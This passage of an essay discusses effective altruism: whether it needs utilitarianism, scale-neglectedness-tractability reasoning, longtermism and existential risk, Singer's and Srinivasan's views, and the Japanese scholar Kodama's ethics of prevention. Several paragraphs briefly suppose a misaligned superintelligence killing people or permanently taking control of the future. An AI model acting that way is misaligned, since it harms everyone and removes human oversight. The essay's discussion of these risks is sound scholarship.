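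These stories show that the argument can move people, but they don't show how often, because thousands of students read the essay every year and Singer picked readers who had acted on it. He also admits in the preface that his figures for the cost of saving a life need revising.

### Does effective altruism need utilitarianism?

Singer and Kodama are both sympathetic to utilitarianism, so a Japanese reader could easily conclude that effective altruism is only for utilitarians. Some Japanese authors treat it that way, including Asa Ito in a 2021 essay on altruism and care. Takeshita and Shimizu, both then at Hokkaido University, argue that people who hold quite different moral theories also have a duty to practise it.

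By this they mean that once someone has a fixed amount of money or time to give, they have a duty to use it as an effective altruist would. This duty doesn't apply in emergencies, since someone who stopped to compare studies would let the child in the pond drown. It applies to choosing a charity, because a few charities achieve far more than the rest, and to choosing a career, which takes up about 80,000 hours (40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years).

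Takeshita and Shimizu begin with consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their consequences. Utilitarianism, the best known of these, supports effective altruism almost by definition. They then change one feature of utilitarianism at a time to see whether the resulting theory still supports effective altruism.

Some theories require only a good enough result, which seems to let a donor pick a mediocre charity. On a more plausible version, a donor may not choose a worse result when a better one would cost no more. On other theories, things besides well-being have value, such as art or biodiversity, and the best donation would be the one that produces the most of them for the money. That is a much thinner kind of effective altruism, since it specifies the method but not the goal. If an act's rightness depends on its actual results, a donation that happens to fail isn't right,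 though recommending it beforehand can still make sense.

Rule consequentialism asks which rules would have the best results if about 90 per cent of people in each new generation absorbed them, taking into account the burden of teaching them. A rule requiring everyone to research charities on their own might be too burdensome. Takeshita and Shimizu therefore restrict it to cases where organisations such as GiveWell help with the research. A reviewer of their paper objected that people would still have to find out which of these organisations to trust. Takeshita and Shimizu reply that there are few enough organisations to check. This reply is stronger for global health than for causes where the evaluators disagree.

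Partial theories, which let people favour those close to them, pose more of a problem for effective altruism. Takeshita and Shimizu examine one that permits an act unless some alternative does more good both in total and when the good is weighted by the recipients' closeness to the giver. Suppose three donations cost the giver the same and do 110, 70 and 80 units of good to others. Weighted by closeness, they score 50, 65 and 55. The theory permits the third donation, even though it is best on neither measure, because neither of the others beats it on both. The first donation beats the others on both measures only if strangers' well-being keeps most of its weight. Someone who cares very little about strangers can therefore hold this theory and reject effective altruism.

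Kant is the harder case, because he denied that good results make an act right. Takeshita and Shimizu rely on his later work, where the duty to help is a duty to make other people's happiness one's own goal. This duty leaves people some freedom over how to help and how much to sacrifice. But someone who has this goal must care whether their help works, and Kant himself wrote that a good will uses every means in its power. He applied the duty to strangers as well as friends. Takeshita and Shimizu therefore argue that a conscientious Kantian donor will study the evidence and do what an effective altruist does.

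The weak step in Takeshita and Shimizu's argument is the move from helping each person to doing the most good overall. They accept that Kant's duty doesn't involve adding up different people's well-being, but assume that, in matters such as global health, someone who tries to help others as much as possible is in effect trying to maximise the well-being of everyone concerned. This is plausible when the choice is between two treatments for the same patients, but choosing a charity usually means choosing whom to help. In Singer's example, the money for one guide dog could cure hundreds of people of blindness. A theory that never adds up different people's well-being doesn't yet give the donor a reason to prefer helping the hundreds.

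A Kantian could reply that everyone has an equal claim to help, so one blind person's claim balances another's and the larger group should get the help. Some non-utilitarian philosophers, including Frances Kamm, have defended such reasoning, though Takeshita and Shimizu don't use it. It would settle the guide dog case, but would be less help in comparing a few deaths with a great many milder illnesses, as charity evaluators often have to do. As it stands, the paper makes a good case that Kantians should give carefully and a weaker one that they should maximise. Takeshita and Shimizu concede that Kant's support is more limited than a consequentialist's.

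Consequentialists and Kantians also disagree about motives, the subject of Kodama's eighth chapter. Somebody who gives to an excellent charity just to look good has done the right thing by most consequentialist standards, but for Kant the gift has no moral worth. They can also disagree about where the money should go. GiveDirectly passes on about 90 cents of each dollar to poor people as cash, to spend as they choose. In 2023 GiveWell reserved its top recommendations for charities it thought were at least ten times as cost-effective as cash. A consequentialist who cares only about well-being should follow GiveWell, but a Kantian has a reason to favour GiveDirectly, because it lets recipients pursue happiness as they see it. The two sides are also divided over animal charities, since Kant thought we have no duties to animals themselves, though some recent Kantians think we do.

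Takeshita and Shimizu describe a simpler way to defend effective altruism without utilitarianism, which they attribute to the philosophers Theron Pummer and Joe Horton. Horton imagines two children about to be crushed by a collapsing building. You could save one or both, but you would lose your arms either way. Most people think you may refuse to make this sacrifice, but that if you make it, you must save both children. Likewise, perhaps nobody has to donate, but anyone who does should choose a charity that does much more good for the same money. The argument relies only on the judgement that it is wrong to leave the second child when saving both requires no greater sacrifice, not on a general theory of right and wrong. But it doesn't imply any duty for people who don't intend to give, and Takeshita and Shimizu, like Singer, think that they have a duty too.

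## Which causes come first, and where do global catastrophic and AI risk fit?

Someone who accepts Horton's argument still has to work out which charity does the most good. It is fairly easy to compare two malaria charities, but much harder to compare malaria with factory farming or the next pandemic. Effective altruists compare whole problems like these to decide where effort does the most good, which they call cause prioritization. Some now put global catastrophic risk first, meaning the risk of an event that seriously damages human well-being worldwide. They worry most about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects.

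### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Effective altruists usually ask three things about a problem. Scale is how much good it would do to solve it. Neglectedness is how little money and work already goes into it, which matters because the first people to tackle a problem tend to take the cheapest opportunities. Tractability is how much of the problem extra effort would solve. The product of the three is the good that an extra dollar does:

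good per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

The last factor measures neglectedness. A million dollars increases funding by 0.1 per cent in a field that already receives a billion, but by 10 per cent in one that receives ten million. A neglected problem can still be a bad choice if others have left it alone because nobody knows how to solve it.

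A donor with a million dollars could fund a malaria programme that would save 200 people at 5,000 dollars a life, which is within GiveWell's range. The donor could instead fund a programme that slightly lowers the risk of human extinction. The expected number of lives saved would then be *p* × (*N* + *wF*), where *p* is the reduction in the risk, *N* the number of people alive now, *F* the number who would live later, and *w* the weight the donor gives to each future person. In this example, *N* is 8 billion and *F* is 80 billion, roughly the number of births in the next six centuries at today's rate.

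| Reduction in extinction risk | Expected lives, counting only people alive now | Expected lives, counting future people equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 88,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | 880 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 | 8.8 |

The risk programme beats the 200 lives saved from malaria in both columns of the top row and falls short in both columns of the bottom row. In the middle row, it wins only if a future person counts for at least 15 per cent as much as a living one. Some philosophers would set this weight at zero, because people who never exist aren't deprived of anything.

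The malaria figure is based on trials and death rates, but nobody can run a trial on human extinction, so the donor has to guess how much a donation reduces the risk. The guess can seem not to matter if the number of future people is large enough. With 80 trillion future people instead of 80 billion, even the bottom row gives 8,000 lives.

However, the size of the future depends on later risks too. If every century carried a one in six chance of extinction, humanity would get through five centuries on average, counting this one. Removing all of this century's risk would raise the average to six. The gain is one century of human life, which is enormous but far less than billions of years. The gain is astronomical only if the risk later falls sharply and stays low.

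### From poverty to AI

The philosopher Alice Crary (2023), in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, writes that the movement originally focused on poverty in the global South and on animals in factory farms. Toby Ord's career shows how that focus changed. He founded Giving What We Can and promised to give away whatever he earned above £18,000 a year, and in 2020 he published *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk. In its second chapter, he says the greatest reason to take these risks seriously is that humanity could lose its whole future. This could happen without extinction. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord describes a totalitarian regime that takes over the whole world and might never lose power.

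Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. In *The case for strong longtermism*, the Oxford philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend a stronger version, on which effects on the far future matter most in many of our decisions. Their argument requires both that the future is big and that we can affect it in ways that don't fade, so they look for "persistent states", conditions that tend to last once the world is in them. Extinction is the clearest example. They also discuss choices between lasting states in which humanity survives, and the worry that we are clueless about the distant effects of our actions.

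AI risk fits this argument well. A system much more capable than people, pursuing goals they never intended, could kill them or permanently take away their control of the future. In October 2026 the London School of Economics launched a Global Priorities Research Group with a $5.3 million donation from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. According to *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives* (Weinberg, 2026), the group will mainly study the largest challenges from transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on a very large scale. Its leaders, Andreas Mogensen and Teruji Thomas, will also study how to weigh the interests of humans, animals and perhaps artificial beings against one another.

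### Srinivasan's objection

Existential risk was already prominent in the movement by 2015, and the philosopher Amia Srinivasan objected to it that year while reviewing MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better*. Srinivasan, in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, cites a report that talk of existential risk dominated much of a conference at Google's headquarters that summer. She traces the interest to a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who estimated that 10^52 people might live in the future if humanity mastered interstellar travel and copied minds onto computers. Suppose that number has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, and that a project lowers the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. The project would still be worth a hundred billion times as much as saving a billion people alive today. (In fact the numbers multiply out to 10^30 expected lives,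 which is ten billion times more again.)

Srinivasan thinks something has gone wrong when such a calculation implies that people should stop buying bed nets. She adds that the less certain the figures are, the less useful the calculation is, and the more easily people can use it to support what they want to believe. Silicon Valley donors such as Peter Thiel and Elon Musk were paying for research on existential risk, and she asks who wouldn't like to believe that their own work is of overwhelming humanitarian importance.

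One can reply that the case for reducing these risks doesn't depend on Bostrom's number. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, counting a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction, and estimates that the world spends less than 0.001 per cent of its GDP on lowering it. He has suggested spending 1 per cent, or about a trillion dollars a year. If a trillion dollars lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it would save an expected 80 million of the people now alive, at 12,500 dollars each. This is two to four times what GiveWell's top charities need to save a life, without counting any future people. If the first hundred billion dollars achieved the same reduction, the cost per life saved would be lower than the charities'.

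This answers the complaint about tiny probabilities and huge populations, but not the one about uncertainty. Ord admits that his estimate is very rough, and the one percentage point is an assumption. A catastrophe can also be quite likely while a particular donation has almost no chance of preventing it. Srinivasan is right that people can easily fool themselves when nobody can measure results. That is a reason to distrust precise comparisons between AI safety and bed nets, but not to think that the risk is small.

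### Singer on extinction

Singer has been more cautious than many of the people he inspired. *The Hinge of History* (Singer, 2021) responds to Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, who had argued that we may be living just before our descendants spread through the galaxy. Singer grants that this could be true, but he warns that every present problem shrinks to almost nothing next to such a future, and that people could justify nearly anything that improved the odds of reaching it. He recalls that Lenin and Stalin used Marx's vision of communism to justify their crimes, which Marx never foresaw. He advises reducing extinction risk in ways that also help people now and in the near future, and says that relieving poverty and educating people are as likely as almost anything else to move things in the right direction.

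Readers on an effective altruism forum disputed this. One thought it extremely unlikely that fighting poverty lowers existential risk as much as AI safety research does, and Singer offers no evidence that it does. Another pointed out that any philosophy that ranks problems by importance, including Singer's own view of the billions of animals on farms, could be used to excuse atrocities. These objections don't undermine the advice to prefer measures with a double benefit. Better surveillance for new diseases, for instance, would help in an ordinary epidemic as well as in a catastrophic one.

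In *Peter Singer — Moral Truths and Moral Secrets*, a 2023 interview with Joseph Walker, Singer said that all moments in the lives of sentient beings are equally important, so he gives future people full weight. But he finds it "pretty inconceivable" that anyone can make a difference a billion years ahead, and thinks it a mistake for the movement to focus primarily on such goals. Walker also asked whether it would be bad if AI caused human extinction but left artificial minds with radically better lives than ours. Singer answered that we should wish them luck. For Singer, then, human extinction isn't a loss in itself if happier beings take our place, but if an AI killed everyone and felt nothing, there would be no happier lives to make up for the loss.

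A year later Singer was urging governments to do much more. In May 2024 he helped draft a statement at a conference in Montenegro on existential threats. In his Bangkok Post column about it, *Will humans survive the next 100 years?*, he writes that governments aren't treating these risks, which include a superintelligence not aligned with our values, with anything like the urgency they deserve. He adds that it would be hard to call Ord's 1 per cent of global GDP too much. That is more than seven times the $130 billion a year that he thinks would lift almost everyone out of extreme poverty. Singer, Rakić and colleagues (2025) repeat the judgement in *Preventing Existential Risks and Other Disasters*.

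The two positions are compatible. Extinction within a century would kill people alive now, so governments can have good reason to prevent it even if nobody can plan for the next billion years. How much governments should spend is also a separate question from where a small movement should send its donations.

The column also reports Ord's 2024 update, which kept his overall estimate of one in six but lowered the risk from climate change and raised the risk from nuclear war. Ord thought chatbots were a less dangerous direction for AI because they aren't agents, but he feared that competition would make companies cut corners on safety. His point about chatbots is now out of date, since by 2026 the leading models routinely work as agents.

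### Kodama on prevention

No title on Kyoto University's list of Kodama's work, as updated in January 2026, mentions effective altruism, longtermism or existential risk. This is only weak evidence that he has not written about them, because the list also omits the 2018 Singer volume, which is recorded in the grants database KAKEN. Some of the work it does include is on closely related topics.

The nearest thing is 『予防の倫理学』 ("The Ethics of Prevention", 2023), a 340-page book on how to prevent accidents, disease, crime and disasters. Kodama also wrote a long-running column of the same title for the publisher's magazine, with instalments on school bullying, disasters and the precautionary principle (the idea that one shouldn't wait for proof before acting against a serious danger). He summarised the book's approach in slides for a 2024 conference on addiction, *予防の倫理学から見た飲酒対策* ("Alcohol policy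 from the viewpoint of the ethics of prevention"). He defines prevention as the attempt to stop a bad event that we can foresee. So we should ask how bad and how probable the event is, whether the measure against it is effective and ethical, and whether that measure would also prevent something good.

Drinking killed about 2.6 million people worldwide in 2019, but Kodama doesn't conclude that governments should eliminate it. Drinking also relaxes people and brings them together, and he argues that these benefits count though they are hard to quantify. He prefers the measures that restrict freedom least, and warns that stricter rules must not deepen discrimination against people with alcohol dependence.

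Kodama's questions about badness and effectiveness correspond roughly to scale and tractability. They don't cover neglectedness because they are for judging a policy against a known danger, not for choosing among dangers. But his last question is useful to ask about AI. Walker put a version of it to Singer, suggesting that if we slow AI down and an asteroid then destroys the Earth, we may have prevented the technology that would have saved us. Singer took this to show how uncertain such long-term thinking is. Anyone using Kodama's method would have to answer the question, though there is no sign that he has applied the method to AI.

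He has applied it to disasters, and has written a good deal about one global catastrophe, the Covid-19 pandemic. He published 『Covid-19の倫理学』 ("The Ethics of Covid-19") in 2022. In a 2021 interview with the magazine *Rinca*, Kodama said that Japan should prepare for future pandemics by studying its own history and other countries, because people had largely forgotten how earlier generations fought infectious disease. He gave a talk on the ethics of social crises in December 2024, and another on the philosophy and ethics of crises at a conference on resilient healthcare in March 2025. Neither the title of the book nor those of the talks suggest an interest in extinction.

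Kodama's funded work on AI concerns the harm it may do in ordinary use. From July 2020 to March 2025 he was one of eight co-investigators on a project about AI and bioethics, which KAKEN lists under Ryuichi Ida of Shiga University. Its keywords include diagnosis, consent, responsibility and medical data. A second project, on the ethical and legal basis of good conduct by digital platform companies, runs from April 2025 to March 2028 under Megumi Yokono of Waseda University. Its keywords include AI ethics, data ethics and privacy. Who is responsible when a hospital's AI misses a tumour on a scan is a different question from whether people could lose control of AI altogether, and no statement by Kodama on loss of control can be traced.

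### Who brought these ideas into Japanese

Other people introduced longtermism to Japanese readers. Toshio Chiba translated MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, which Misuzu Shobo published in 2024. Volunteers preparing a Japanese introductory course on effective altruism translated part of Ord's *The Precipice* with his special permission, and posted it as *This is a Japanese translation of "The Precipice (To read: Chapter 2)"*. They render existential risk as 存亡リスク (*sonbō risuku*), from a word that means "survival or ruin". Like Ord's term, the Japanese one covers more than extinction.

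Some Japanese writing on the future doesn't depend on the movement. 『未来倫理』 ("Future Ethics"), a paperback by the philosopher Hiroshi Toya, explains what the present generation owes to people not yet born. Its first example is the car, whose emissions may badly harm people born a hundred years from now. One can accept a duty not to harm them without accepting that the far future should take priority over fighting malaria.

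Akira Kurahone's translation of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2017, so Japanese readers had the main argument about losing control of AI three years before *The Precipice*. Minao Kukita, a philosopher at Nagoya University, takes a different view in a 2021 talk, *リスク社会の新たな局面* ("A new phase of the risk society"). Kukita accepts that huge numbers of connected AI systems could set off a catastrophe that nobody predicted, but suggests that the greater danger may be harms that spread unnoticed until people regard them as normal and no longer feel them.
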